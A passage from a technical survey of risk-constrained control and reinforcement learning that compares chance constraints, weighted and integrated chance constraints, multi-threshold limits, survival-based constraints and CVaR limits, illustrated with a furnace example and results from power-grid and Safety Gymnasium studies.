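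Neither the main text nor the experimental appendix reports how far costs exceeded the budget. So the comparison doesn't show whether the probability constraint led to worse violations than the CVaR constraint.

Even with that statistic, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because many of these policies did not satisfy the constraint they were trained on. If the average cost of the worst 2% of runs is within the budget, at most 2% of runs can exceed it. CVaR-CPO exceeded the budget in 3.8% of runs in EcoAnt, so on average it cannot have met its CVaR constraint. That is a training error and doesn't count against CVaR as a constraint. In IcyLake, CPPO behaved like a policy with no constraint. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings for it, and all of them led to violation rates between 32% and 37%.

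The same caution applies to the indicator. CPO exceeded the budget in 6.0% of PointGoal runs, three times the permitted 2%. If these violations turned out to be severe, training error could be the reason, and a policy that exceeded the budget in exactly 2% of runs might have milder or more severe violations. Comparing only seeds that met the limit would help, but no CPO seed met it in EcoAnt or PointGoal.

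Training error also affects the argument that Canary restrains severity. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended up breaking the Cantelli constraint, even though the violation rates were below 2%. In the median seed, the mean lay 6.1 standard deviations below the budget in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, instead of the required 7. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The observed rates were far lower because the inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance, and these were not the worst case.

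Some protection remains, because for a given mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average cost of the worst 2% of runs is at most μ + 7σ. In PointGoal, this limit is 2σ above the budget of 100, so the budget equals μ + 5σ. Since costs cannot be negative, σ is at most 100/5 = 20, and the worst 2% of runs in the median seed have an average cost of at most 140. The same calculation gives about 172 for EcoAnt, where the budget is 150. The true averages may be much lower than these limits. The limits also rely on a variance estimated from samples, which misses any extreme cost too rare to appear in them.

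Tangri and Calliess report that violations were about two million times more common in EcoAnt, and about 30,000 times more common in PointGoal, than they would be if costs followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A designer who assumed a normal distribution would therefore underestimate how often violations happen, and probably also how large they are.

### Certifying a policy before using it

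One way to separate the effects of the constraint from those of poor training is to reject any policy that hasn't been shown to meet the constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proposes two methods that do this. Both track the remaining budget during a run, rounding the starting budget down and each cost up. They also reserve part of the budget for the discounted costs after a fixed number of steps. These approximations can make a policy look less safe than it is, but never safer.

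The first method builds a model of the system from samples, then calculates a certificate, an upper bound on the violation probability:

1. For every combination of state and action, draw a fixed number of next states from a simulator. Use them to estimate the transition probabilities, together with a range of other probabilities that the data do not rule out.
2. For each state, remaining budget and step, calculate the violation probability backwards from the last step, always using the least favourable probabilities in that range.
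3. Among the policies whose calculated violation probability is below ε by a chosen safety margin, pick the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, return no policy.

The same samples work for every policy, so the program can choose a policy after seeing the data without testing each candidate separately. With high probability, the chosen policy satisfies the original chance constraint. Lu and Yi also prove that no method of this kind can work with fewer samples in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many. The guarantee assumes that each action can lead to only a limited number of next states and that a planner can solve the optimisation in the last step.

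The remaining budget plays the same role as the bit in the binary-state programme of Schmid and colleagues, but holds more information. The policy can act more carefully when little of the budget is left. But any overrun sets the remaining budget to −1, so a total of 26 and a total of 500 lead to the same entry in the table.

Lu and Yi first tested the method on an artificial task with eight decisions, each between a safe action and a risky one with a higher reward. At most 13% of runs may exceed the budget of 0.5. With 500 or 1,000 samples for each state and action, the program produced no policy. With 2,000, it produced a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more, it produced one in every trial. Every policy it produced met the constraint. With 8 million samples, the average return was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best policy that meets the constraint.

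For comparison, Lu and Yi also limited the expected cost to 13% of the budget, or 0.065. By Markov's inequality, a policy that meets this limit exceeds the budget in at most 13% of runs. This requirement is much stricter than the chance constraint, and the average return was only 3.908. This task can't be used to test whether the chance constraint leads to severe failures, because a run incurs the safety cost at most once. With discounting, a violating run costs between 0.51 and 1, so it exceeds the budget of 0.5 by at most 0.5.

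The second test is more relevant to severity because its safety cost measures how badly transmission lines are overloaded, in a model of a small power grid with a battery. At most 15% of runs may have a total cost above 0.3. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the program found the best policy that meets this chance constraint in all 60 trials. That policy's return is 4.464, about 0.2% higher than the 4.455 possible when the average overload is limited to 0.045.

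The best policy under the chance constraint presumably has an average overload above 0.045, since otherwise it would also have satisfied the other limit. Its slightly higher reward therefore probably came with more overload. But the main text gives no figure for the overload beyond the threshold, so the gain may come either from more frequent small overloads or from a few large ones.

The second method trains a policy with a policy gradient on complete runs, without estimating transition probabilities. The policy takes the current state, the time and the remaining budget as inputs. The gradient again relies on the 0/1 indicator, so it has the same shortage of informative runs. In the artificial task, training took 168 million runs. Training is proven only to approach a point where small changes bring no further improvement, so the resulting policy may not be close to the best one.

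After training, the program tests the policy on fresh runs. It can't reuse the training runs because they helped select the policy, which may have looked safe on them only by luck. The program accepts the policy if the violation rate in the fresh runs, plus half the safety margin, is at most ε. Otherwise it returns no policy. With the artificial task's margin of 0.35 percentage points, the formula requires about 602,000 fresh runs to keep the chance of accepting an unsafe policy to at most 5%.

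If a policy passes the test, then with high probability the constraint permits its remaining violations, however severe they are. The test doesn't measure their severity, but it could with almost no extra work. In the artificial task, training aims for a violation rate of at most 12.3%. At that rate, 602,000 runs would contain about 74,000 violations, and the program would only have to record each violation's full cost instead of setting the remaining budget to −1.

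## Weighting violations by size and setting several limits

Recording the size of each violation shows how severe a policy's failures are but doesn't limit their severity. To limit it, a designer has to include size in the constraint. The designer can weight each violation by its size and limit the average weight, or keep counting violations but set separate limits for several sizes.

A weighted chance constraint has the form

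E[f(max(g, 0))] ≤ K.

The weight function f is zero when the excess is zero and increases as the excess grows. K is the highest average weight the designer accepts. Roald, Misra and colleagues (2015) introduced this form for electricity grids in *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies*.

If f is a step function, equal to 1 for every positive excess, the average weight is the violation probability, and the constraint is the ordinary chance constraint with K = ε. A linear weight, f(y) = y, limits the expected excess and makes an overshoot of 40 degrees count 20 times as much as one of 2 degrees. With a quadratic weight, y², it counts 400 times as much, and with the exponential weight exp(y/5) − 1, about 6,000 times.

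### Weighted violations in the furnace

The four furnace policies have these average weights:

| Policy | Reward | Step | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 2 degrees over in 5% of runs | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| B: 40 degrees over in 5% | 11 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 80 | 149 |
| C: 1 degree over in 8% | 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.018 |
| D: 30 degrees over in 1% | 10.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

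Capping the expected excess at 0.15 admits A and C and excludes the two policies with severe failures. C has the higher reward, so it is the solution, although 8% of its runs break the limit and the operator originally permitted 5%. The weighted constraint allows more frequent violations if they are small enough. If the 5% was a real requirement, the operator has to keep the chance constraint as well, and only A satisfies both.

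A linear weight allows trades in the other direction too. The same limit of 0.15 permits an overshoot of 0.15 degrees in every run, or of 150 degrees in one run out of a thousand. Under a quadratic limit of 0.3, an overshoot in one run out of a thousand can be at most 17 degrees. In general, Markov's inequality gives

P(excess > u) ≤ K / f(u),

so the linear limit guarantees an overshoot of more than 100 degrees in at most 0.15% of runs, and the quadratic limit guarantees it in at most 0.003%. Neither guarantees anything about how often small violations happen. A convex weight that is zero inside the safe range cannot jump at the limit, so tiny violations add almost nothing to the average, however common they are.

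In the example of the furnace with heat surges, the policy that met the 5% chance constraint with the least cooling used 1.5 units per run and left every 60-degree surge uncooled. Weighting violations linearly by size removes the advantage of neglecting the largest surges but creates no advantage in cooling them, because each degree of cooling takes the same number of units and reduces the expected excess by the same amount in every surge. If the operator limits the expected excess to 3 degrees, the minimum is again 1.5 units per run, and one of the policies that achieves it still leaves every 60-degree surge uncooled.

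A quadratic weight breaks the tie, because the last degree of a large overshoot adds more weight than the last degree of a small one. With a limit of 67.5 squared degrees, the best policy also uses 1.5 units per run, but it uses them all to cool the 60-degree surges by 30 degrees. The worst overshoot falls from 60 degrees to 30. The share of runs that exceed the temperature limit rises from 5% to 20%, because the policy no longer cools the smaller surges.

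### Convexity and the integrated chance constraint

Suppose two furnace plans each overshoot the temperature limit by 20 degrees in 5% of runs, but in different runs, and otherwise stay exactly at the limit. If the margin is linear in the plan, a plan halfway between them overshoots by 10 degrees in 10% of runs. Both original plans satisfy a 5% chance constraint, but the halfway plan violates it, so the feasible set is not convex. The expected excess is 1 degree for all three plans, while the expected squared excess is 10 for the halfway plan and 20 for each original plan.

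Roald and colleagues prove the general result. For each possible disturbance in their model, the overload is a linear function of the control policy. A convex f applied to a linear function is convex, and averaging over the disturbances preserves convexity. If the margin is convex but not linear, f must also be non-decreasing. The result holds for any distribution of disturbances but not for every system. A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side has a non-convex margin, and no weight function removes that non-convexity.

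The linear version is older. Klein Haneveld (1986), in *On Integrated Chance Constraints*, describes it under the name integrated chance constraint. Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk, in *Integrated chance constraints*, present such constraints as quantitative alternatives to chance constraints. When the disturbance has finitely many possible values, they describe the feasible set by linear inequalities and base an efficient algorithm on them. One way to write such a constraint for N equally likely scenarios is to give each scenario an excess variable sᵢ and require

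sᵢ ≥ gᵢ, sᵢ ≥ 0, and (s₁ + … + s_N)/N ≤ K.

Unlike sample average approximation, this needs no on/off switches, and every further degree of excess uses up more of the allowance.

*An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints* (Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk, 2009) applies the constraint to decisions over several periods, in planning the assets and liabilities of Dutch pension funds. The constraints limit short-term risk, which had become a concern because of new guidelines from the Dutch regulator. Basak and Shapiro's limit on an investor's expected loss has the same form, with state prices as additional weights. The 2015 power-flow study with the linear weight is an example from control, because the optimiser chooses a feedback rule for the generators as well as their planned output.

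### Overloads in two power-grid studies

Roald and colleagues tested the weights in 2015 on the IEEE RTS96 system, a standard test grid, with modified line and generator capacities. Two groups of wind farms had forecast outputs of 125 and 175 MW, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 13.1 MW. Generators compensated for forecast errors in proportion to the total error. They solved the problem with step, linear and quadratic weights, then simulated each solution with 10,000 random forecast errors.

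The costs were nearly identical: $16,546 with the standard chance constraint, $16,547 with the linear weight and $16,562 with the quadratic one. Three transmission lines reached their limits. Under the standard constraint, each was overloaded in about 10% of samples, the permitted rate. The linear weight made overloads more frequent on two lines and less frequent on one, and the quadratic weight kept them below 10% of samples on all three. Only line 23 had overloads above 5 MW. Both weights made these large overloads less common, and the quadratic weight almost eliminated them.

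This is direct evidence that a weighted constraint can reduce severe violations at almost no extra cost. It is based on how often overloads exceeded each of several sizes, data that most of the other experiments lack. On line 23, the linear weight led to more overloads in total but fewer large ones. With normally distributed flows, that can only happen if the flow's standard deviation falls, so the optimiser must have changed how the generators respond to wind. A chance constraint can have the opposite effect, widening the spread of flows and making violations more severe.

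The comparison between weights is harder to interpret, because the study used a limit of 0.1 for lines in all three problems even though the units differ. The limit means a 10% probability of overload in the chance constraint, an expected overload of 0.1 MW with the linear weight, and an expected squared overload of 0.1 MW² with the quadratic weight. If line flow is normally distributed, the linear limit is stricter than the chance constraint only when the flow's standard deviation exceeds about 2.1 MW, and the quadratic limit only when it exceeds about 1.6 MW. Part of the quadratic weight's advantage may therefore come from a stricter limit rather than from the shape of the weight. The simulated errors also followed the normal distribution that the optimiser assumed, so the study doesn't show how the weights perform when large errors are more common than expected.

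Weighting violations by size can allow them to happen often. With the linear and quadratic weights, the optimiser gave a tiny share of the balancing work to some generators already running at full output. Those generators exceeded their limits in half of all samples, but by less than 0.1 MW. A standard chance constraint with a low ε would forbid this, although an engineer might consider it harmless.

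Convexity also allows more realistic control rules. Roald, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Curtailment and Reserves*, model a grid operator who can cap a wind farm's output. A cap produces a kink in the response to wind, which makes the standard chance constraint non-convex. With a linear weight, the problem stays convex for any given caps. They tested this on the IEEE 118-bus system, another standard test grid, with 25 wind plants, 25% more load and 25% less transmission capacity. They kept the expected violation of each uncertain limit at or below 0.1 MW and found a solution within a couple of minutes on a laptop.

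Capping two highly variable wind plants at 45 MW below their average output reduced total cost by about 6%, compared with letting all the plants provide reserves without caps. The caps wasted some wind energy but reduced fluctuations, so the grid needed fewer reserves. The study doesn't compare violation sizes with those under a standard chance constraint, so it supports the weighted form as a practical planning tool but adds no evidence on whether it makes violations less severe.

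The weight has to apply only to the excess over the limit, not to the whole quantity. Chertkov and Dvorkin (2017), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Primary Frequency Response*, use the weight exp(output/limit) for a generator's upper limit, with separate constraints for small and large frequency deviations. This weight is convex and easy to compute, but it is also positive inside the safe range. It equals 1.65 at half the limit, 2.72 at the limit and only 3.00 at 10% above it. Ignoring the split by frequency deviation, a generator that always runs exactly at its limit has about the same average weight as one that runs at half its limit 90% of the time and at two and a half times its limit the other 10%. A bound on this average therefore restricts ordinary high output as well as violations.

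### Separate limits for larger violations

The expected excess has another form that connects it to chance constraints:

E[max(g, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ P(g > u) du.

If we plot the probability of exceeding the limit by more than u against u, the chance constraint bounds the curve's height at u = 0. A constraint with linear weights bounds the area under the curve, which is why it is called "integrated". For furnace policy A, the curve is 5% high and 2 degrees wide, so the area is 0.10 degrees. A designer can also bound the curve's height at several points, allowing a lower probability for each larger violation.

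Suppose the operator keeps the original 5% limit and adds a second constraint that a run may exceed the temperature limit by more than 10 degrees with probability at most 0.5%. C still fails the original constraint. B and D fail the new one, because 5% and 1% of their runs, respectively, overshoot by more than 10 degrees, so only A satisfies both. A earns 1 unit less reward than B, but the operator keeps the guarantee on how often violations happen, which the weighted constraint alone does not provide.

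The extra threshold also makes a wide spread more expensive. For a normally distributed margin with mean m and standard deviation σ, the two constraints are

m + 1.645σ ≤ 0 and m + 2.576σ ≤ 10.

If σ is below 10.7 degrees, the 5% constraint implies the 0.5% constraint on exceeding the limit by more than 10 degrees. Above that, the mean must be lowered by 2.576 degrees for each additional degree of σ, instead of 1.645. The earlier plan, with σ = 40 degrees and a mean 66 degrees below the limit, now fails because its mean would have to be 93 degrees below. Under Gaussian noise, both constraints are still ordinary inequalities that a solver can handle.

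The constraints don't limit severity above the highest threshold. If 0.5% of runs may exceed 10 degrees, they may exceed it by 400. In the furnace with surges, the policy that meets both constraints with the least cooling uses 3.75 units per run instead of 1.5, and it still leaves 60-degree surges uncooled in 0.5% of all runs. In the other violating runs, it cools only enough to bring the overshoot down to exactly 10 degrees. More thresholds would shrink the share of runs with unlimited overshoot but not eliminate it.

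The two probability limits bound the expected excess only if there is also a hard cap on how far a run can exceed the temperature limit. If no run can exceed it by more than 60 degrees, the expected excess is at most 10 · 5% + 50 · 0.5% = 0.75 degrees. The cap can come from physics or from a constraint that holds for every possible disturbance, but no controller can guarantee a cap if unbounded Gaussian noise acts directly on the temperature.

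Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, give the general form for financial losses. The designer specifies a permitted probability ε(u) for every loss size u, which never increases as u grows. A policy is acceptable if

P(g > u) ≤ ε(u) for every u ≥ 0.

A constant ε(u) gives the ordinary chance constraint, and a staircase gives a finite list of limits. The paper also defines Loss VaR, which measures how far a policy is from being acceptable. For thresholds u₁, …, uₙ with permitted probabilities ε₁, …, εₙ, Loss VaR is the largest value, over all k, of VaR(g) at εₖ minus uₖ. For the furnace, this is how many degrees cooler every run would have to be for the policy to pass. With the two limits above, it is 30 for B, 20 for D and 1 for C. For A it is −8, so every run could be 8 degrees hotter and the policy would still pass.

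In one of their examples, a financial institution may default with probability at most 0.5%, in line with the European Solvency 2 rules for insurers. A default larger than 5% of its initial capital may have probability at most 0.1%, and one larger than 10% at most 0.05%. They also prove that a limit on CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, gives no such control at any threshold above zero, because large gains in some outcomes can offset large losses in others.

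Controlling the curve explicitly means giving up convexity. Bignozzi and colleagues show that their measure is convex only if it permits no losses. Outside special cases such as Gaussian noise, several thresholds are therefore as hard to optimise as one, and each needs its own estimate of a rare event. In dynamic programming, the bit that records whether a run has been safe becomes a number that records the highest threshold crossed so far. With two thresholds, this number can take three values instead of two, so the table of states grows by half.

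### Survival that depends on the depth of violations

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a training run a probability of "survival" that depends on the size of the violation at that step. The probability is exp(−kc), where c ≥ 0 is the size of the violation and k sets how quickly the probability falls as c grows. The simulated run doesn't stop when there is a violation. The program multiplies the current reward and the value of all later rewards by this probability, so a large violation reduces the policy's reward more than a small one. The method can also require the survival probability, averaged over a random stopping time, to reach a chosen level.

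After violations that add up to G, the survival probability is exp(−kG). A lower limit on survival is therefore an upper limit on the average of 1 − exp(−kG), which is a weighted constraint whose weight levels off as G grows. At k = 0.2, the value in the main experiment, the weight is 0.18 for a total violation of 1, 0.63 for 5 and 0.98 for 20. Increasing the total from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.02 to the weight.

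For severe failures, this weight behaves almost like the 0/1 indicator. If an operator applied it to the furnace and limited its average to 1%, only D, whose overshoots are 30 degrees, would pass. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival can stay the same while the expected total violation grows without limit. They also show that survival does determine the expected total when the total violation at the stopping time follows an exponential distribution. The expected total is then at most d exactly when the survival probability is at least 1/(1 + kd).

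The method does avoid one weakness of a joint chance constraint, which gives a policy no incentive to return to safety after a first violation. Under this method, past violations multiply the value of every future action by the same factor, so they don't change which action is best. The incentive to avoid further violations stays as strong as it was before the first.

The main experiment trained simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk. Violations included excessive joint torques and ground forces above 1.3 times body weight. The survival method's best policies scored 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9% for similarity to human walking, compared with 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6% for an established method that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. With 90 muscles, the survival method reached its best score after 21 million steps, while the established method took 90 million. Each result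 comes from only three training runs. The experiment shows that the signal works for a difficult control task, but it didn't include a chance-constrained policy, so it doesn't show whether the survival method reduces severe violations relative to one.

On eight tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, where the limit applies to expected total cost, the results depended on the distribution of violations. The exponential case fitted best in Ant and HalfCheetah, two walking and running tasks. It did not fit in CarButton, where one version of the method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on k. The authors state that the method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions and no general guarantee on total cost.

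### Choosing and defending a weight

A weight function sets how many small violations are as bad as one large one, so the designer can start by asking the people who bear the damage. Suppose a 2-degree overshoot costs the furnace operator €100 in extra inspections and a 40-degree overshoot costs €40,000 for a new lining. The larger overshoot is 20 times the size and costs 400 times as much, which matches a quadratic weight. The designer can check whether the curve fits between these points by using repair costs at two or three other sizes. The designer can also use the estimated damage as the weight, and then K is an acceptable average loss in euros per run.

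Weighting can't correct an excess that measures the wrong thing, such as a car's overlap with an obstacle instead of its speed. Roald and colleagues add that generator and line violations have different consequences and could have different weights, though their experiments use the same type of weight for both. They justify linear and quadratic weights by citing earlier studies that used them for overloads after equipment failures. That precedent is reasonable but doesn't replace damage data for a particular line.

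A convex weight overstates the harm of large violations when damage levels off. Once a furnace lining has cracked, further heating may add little damage, but a quadratic weight would still make the controller use more cooling to prevent it. A weight that levels off would describe the damage better, but it makes the problem non-convex and brings back the incentive to stop limiting violations in the worst runs. The operator has no reason to remove that incentive if it reflects the actual damage. A convex weight is more cautious, however, if the curve levels off only because nobody has estimated the damage beyond a certain point.

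A steeply weighted average also depends most on the outcomes with the least data. Suppose a policy overshoots by 400 degrees in one run out of 10,000 and is otherwise safe. Its expected squared excess is 16, more than 50 times a limit of 0.3, but a sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such run and giving an estimate of zero. If the distribution's tail is long enough, the expected squared excess is infinite even though the expected excess is finite, and the expected value of an exponential weight can be infinite when both are finite. Bignozzi and colleagues note that some loss distributions do not even have a finite mean. Separate limits at a few thresholds still make sense for those distributions.

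Under mild conditions, their measure is also stable for a staircase of limits, so a small error in the estimated distribution changes the measure only a little. But it can be very unstable if the permitted probability keeps falling towards zero as losses grow. They construct two nearly identical distributions, one of which is acceptable while the other could not be made acceptable with any finite amount of capital. A designer should therefore set the highest threshold where data or physical knowledge can still support the permitted probability, and use a hard cap beyond it if one is available.

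Thresholds are easier than a weight to explain to a regulator or a customer. Bignozzi and colleagues suggest a questionnaire in which an investor states how many days out of 100 may bring any loss, a loss above a first level, a loss above a second, and so on. Another option is to use the distribution of losses under an existing benchmark as ε(u). For example, an engineer replacing a controller that has run acceptably for years could require the new one to exceed each temperature no more often than the old one did. This avoids choosing numbers from scratch, but the old controller's record must be long enough to include its rare failures.

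The designer can check how much the choice of weight matters by recomputing the policy with a different plausible weight. In the furnace example, the linear, quadratic and exponential weights all rank the policies in the same order, with C safest and B worst. An operator who limits the average weight to A's level gets C under all three, so the exact curve does not affect the decision. The decision does depend on whether the 5% limit on frequency also applies.

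## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

To use a weight function or a list of thresholds, the designer must judge how bad violations of different sizes are. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) requires only two numbers, the share ε of runs that counts as the tail and a limit d on the average outcome in that tail. If the designer limits the CVaR of the margin and sets d to zero, this also guarantees the original chance constraint.

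### A formula for the tail average

CVaR looks awkward to optimise. A program has to find the quantile (VaR) before it can average the outcomes beyond it, and the quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000) with a formula that finds both at once:

CVaR(g) = min over t of { t + E[max(g − t, 0)]/ε }.

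Raising t by a small amount h increases the first term by h and reduces the second by h · P(g > t)/ε, because each run with a margin above t now exceeds t by h less. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a share ε of runs have margins above t, and rises after that, so the minimum is at t = VaR. If exactly a share ε of runs have margins above VaR, dividing by ε turns the expectation into the average amount by which those margins exceed VaR. Adding VaR gives the average margin of those runs.

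When many runs have the same margin, the formula includes only enough of them to fill the tail. Furnace policy D overshoots the limit by 30 degrees in 1% of runs and stays 10 degrees below it in the rest. At ε = 5%, its VaR is −10 and the formula gives −10 + (1% · 40)/5% = −2, which is the average of 1% of runs at +30 and 4% at −10.

An optimiser can treat t as one more decision variable. With N equally likely scenarios, CVaR(g) ≤ d becomes

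sᵢ ≥ gᵢ − t, sᵢ ≥ 0, and t + (s₁ + … + s_N)/(εN) ≤ d.

This constraint is nearly the integrated chance constraint of Klein Haneveld, except that each sᵢ measures the excess over t, which the solver chooses, instead of over the safety limit. If the margin is convex in the plan, the constraint is convex too.

### Why CVaR implies the chance constraint

The second term of the formula is never negative, so CVaR is at least as large as VaR. If CVaR(g) ≤ 0, then VaR(g) ≤ 0, which is the chance constraint.

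Another derivation shows how much caution this adds. Replace the 0/1 indicator of a violation with a ramp, max(1 + g/s, 0), which leaves zero at a distance s inside the safe range, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising beyond it. The ramp is never below the indicator, so if its average is at most ε, the violation probability is too. Multiplying that condition by s/ε and rearranging gives

−s + E[max(g + s, 0)]/ε ≤ 0,

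which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with t = −s. Requiring CVaR(g) ≤ 0 therefore amounts to imposing the ramp constraint with the most favourable s.

No convex replacement for the indicator is less cautious than CVaR. A convex function that is at least 1 at the limit lies above its tangent there, and if it is also never negative, it lies above one of the ramps. This makes CVaR a natural approximation when the chance constraint is too hard to solve. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) write in *CC-VPSTO*, a paper on robot motion planning, that CVaR constraints are more conservative than chance constraints but are smooth and convex, so standard solvers can handle them.

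### Positive limits, 0/1 costs and safe runs in the tail

The guarantee on frequency depends on the limit being zero. With a positive limit d, CVaR(g) ≤ d implies only that VaR(g) ≤ d, so the margin exceeds d with probability at most ε. For example, a furnace that runs 2.5 degrees too hot in every run satisfies CVaR(g) ≤ 2.5.

Whether a CVaR limit restricts the severity of failures depends on what quantity the designer averages. If the quantity is the 0/1 failure indicator and a share p of runs fails, its CVaR is p/ε, or 1 if p is larger than ε. A limit of 0.2 at ε = 5% then means p ≤ 1%, which is stricter than a chance constraint of p ≤ 5% but still doesn't limit how severe the failures are.

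Even a quantity that measures size can mislead, because safe runs inside the tail can offset deep failures. The furnace policies show this at ε = 5%:

| Policy | Reward | Runs that break the limit | CVaR of the signed margin | CVaR of the excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 2 degrees over | 10 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| B: 40 degrees over | 11 | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| C: 1 degree over | 12 | 8% | 1 | 1 |
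| D: 30 degrees over | 10.5 | 1% | −2 | 6 |

On the signed margin, D is the only policy that passes a limit of zero, even though its failures reach 30 degrees above the limit. Four fifths of its tail consists of runs 10 degrees below the limit, and these outweigh the failures in the average. Safe runs further below the limit can offset larger overshoots. For example, if they stayed 100 degrees below it, 1% of runs could overshoot by 400 degrees and the policy would still pass. Bignozzi and colleagues object to CVaR for the same reason, that large gains can offset large losses.

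If we average the excess instead, the offset disappears because safe runs count as zero. The CVaR limit must then be positive, since a limit of zero would forbid every violation. A limit of 2.5 degrees allows A and C, and C has the higher reward, although 8% of its runs break the temperature limit. If the operator adds the 5% chance constraint, only A is allowed.

When at most a share ε of runs fails, the CVaR of the excess equals the expected excess divided by ε. With the chance constraint in place at ε = 5%, limiting the CVaR to 2.5 degrees is therefore the same as limiting the expected excess to 0.125 degrees, which is the linear weight in another unit. The choice between the two limits is mostly a matter of convenience. An operator may find "the worst 5% of runs overshoot by 2.5 degrees on average" easier to judge than an average over all runs.

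Like the linear weight, CVaR is unaffected by how the excess is spread within the tail. In the furnace with heat surges, suppose the operator limits the CVaR of the excess to 30 degrees at ε = 5%. The least cooling that meets this limit is 1.5 units per run, the same as under the 5% chance constraint. One policy that uses this amount cools every 60-degree surge to a 30-degree overshoot. Another cools three quarters of these surges to a 20-degree overshoot and leaves the rest uncooled, so one run in 80 still overshoots by 60 degrees.

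A limit d on the CVaR of the excess also limits how often very large failures happen. For any u above d, the probability that the excess is larger than u is at most εd/u. With ε = 5% and d = 2.5 degrees, at most 0.25% of runs can overshoot by more than 50 degrees, whereas the chance constraint alone would allow up to 5%.

### Estimating the tail during training

In reinforcement learning, the constrained quantity is usually the total safety cost C of a run, and the constraint is CVaR(C) ≤ d. The simplest estimate sorts the costs of recent runs and averages the highest fraction ε of them. To improve the policy, the program can fix t at the estimated quantile and use max(C − t, 0) as the cost of each run in an ordinary policy gradient. Fixing t is harmless because t minimizes the formula for CVaR, so a small change in t barely affects the result.

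A run with a cost of 500 then changes the policy much more than one just over the quantile, whereas an indicator would weight both equally. But runs below the quantile contribute nothing, so only about 50 runs in a batch of 1,000 are informative at ε = 5%.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) avoids some of this waste by learning the distribution of future costs from every step of every run. The version that Jung and colleagues tested assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation. At ε = 5%, CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. That assumption understates long tails. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2023), Yang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that can predict any quantile of the cost distribution.

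Both kinds of estimate can drive a multiplier, which the program raises when the estimated CVaR is above d and lowers when it is below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR − d)),

where η is a step size. Trust-region methods, such as Kim and Oh's trust-region CVaR (2022), instead restrict how far each update can move the policy, so that an estimate based on the old policy's runs remains roughly valid for the new one. CVaR-CPO also works this way, and its violations in EcoAnt show that a trust region does not guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit.

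A CVaR limit allows larger rare extremes than the Cantelli constraint does. In the earlier example, the budget is 25, ε = 2% and ordinary runs have a cost of 10. If one run in a thousand has a higher cost, that cost can reach 310 under the CVaR limit but only 77 under the Cantelli constraint.

### Safe Langevin soft actor-critic

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) point out in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that WCSAC sets its multiplier λ using the CVaR its own network predicts, so the penalty stays too small if the network underestimates the tail early in training. Their method instead updates λ using the CVaR of the total costs in recent runs. The policy still learns from predicted quantiles. For each state and action, the program averages quantiles drawn from the upper share ε and subtracts λ times that average from the predicted reward.

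The other change, the "Langevin" part, is unrelated to tail risk. Several networks predict the reward, and training adds random noise to their updates so that they do not all settle on the same poor solution.

The main experiment covers ten tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a limit of 25 on the cost of a run. Keswani and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and compared theirs with WCSAC and four methods that limit the expected cost. It had the lowest average cost in seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie at zero. They report cost reductions of 19% to 63% in the velocity tasks. The costs and returns next to those of WCSAC were:

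| Task | What incurs a cost | Safe Langevin: cost | Safe Langevin: return | WCSAC: cost | WCSAC: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | each step above a speed limit | 3.6 | 3,104 | 10.6 | 2,846 |
| HalfCheetah | same | 0.0 | 2,828 | 0.0 | 2,814 |
| Walker2d | same | 5.1 | 3,004 | 29.1 | 2,705 |
| Swimmer | same | 2.4 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 18.2 |
| Humanoid | same | 0.0 | 5,184 | 7.2 | 2,995 |
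| Hopper | same | 12.5 | 1,293 | 15.4 | 1,040 |
| CarCircle | touching a wall | 8.9 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 17.0 |
| PointCircle | touching a wall | 19.2 | 46.7 | 10.7 | 36.4 |
| CarGoal | depth inside a hazard | 10.1 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal | depth inside a hazard | 16.9 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

These results are weak evidence about severe failures, because the paper reports costs averaged over runs and gives no tail averages. The tail in the constraint was also the worst half of all runs (ε = 50%), so as a chance constraint it guarantees only that no more than half of the runs cost over 25. Since costs cannot be negative, the average of the worst 5% can be up to 20 times the overall average, so it could be as high as 71 in the Ant task.

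In eight of the tasks, the cost counts steps or contacts, so a robot that exceeds the speed limit tenfold for one step incurs the same cost as one that barely exceeds it. Only the two Goal tasks measure depth. In those tasks, WCSAC had a lower cost than the new method and about half the return. Both methods kept their average cost within the limit, so the new method may just have used more of the cost it was allowed.

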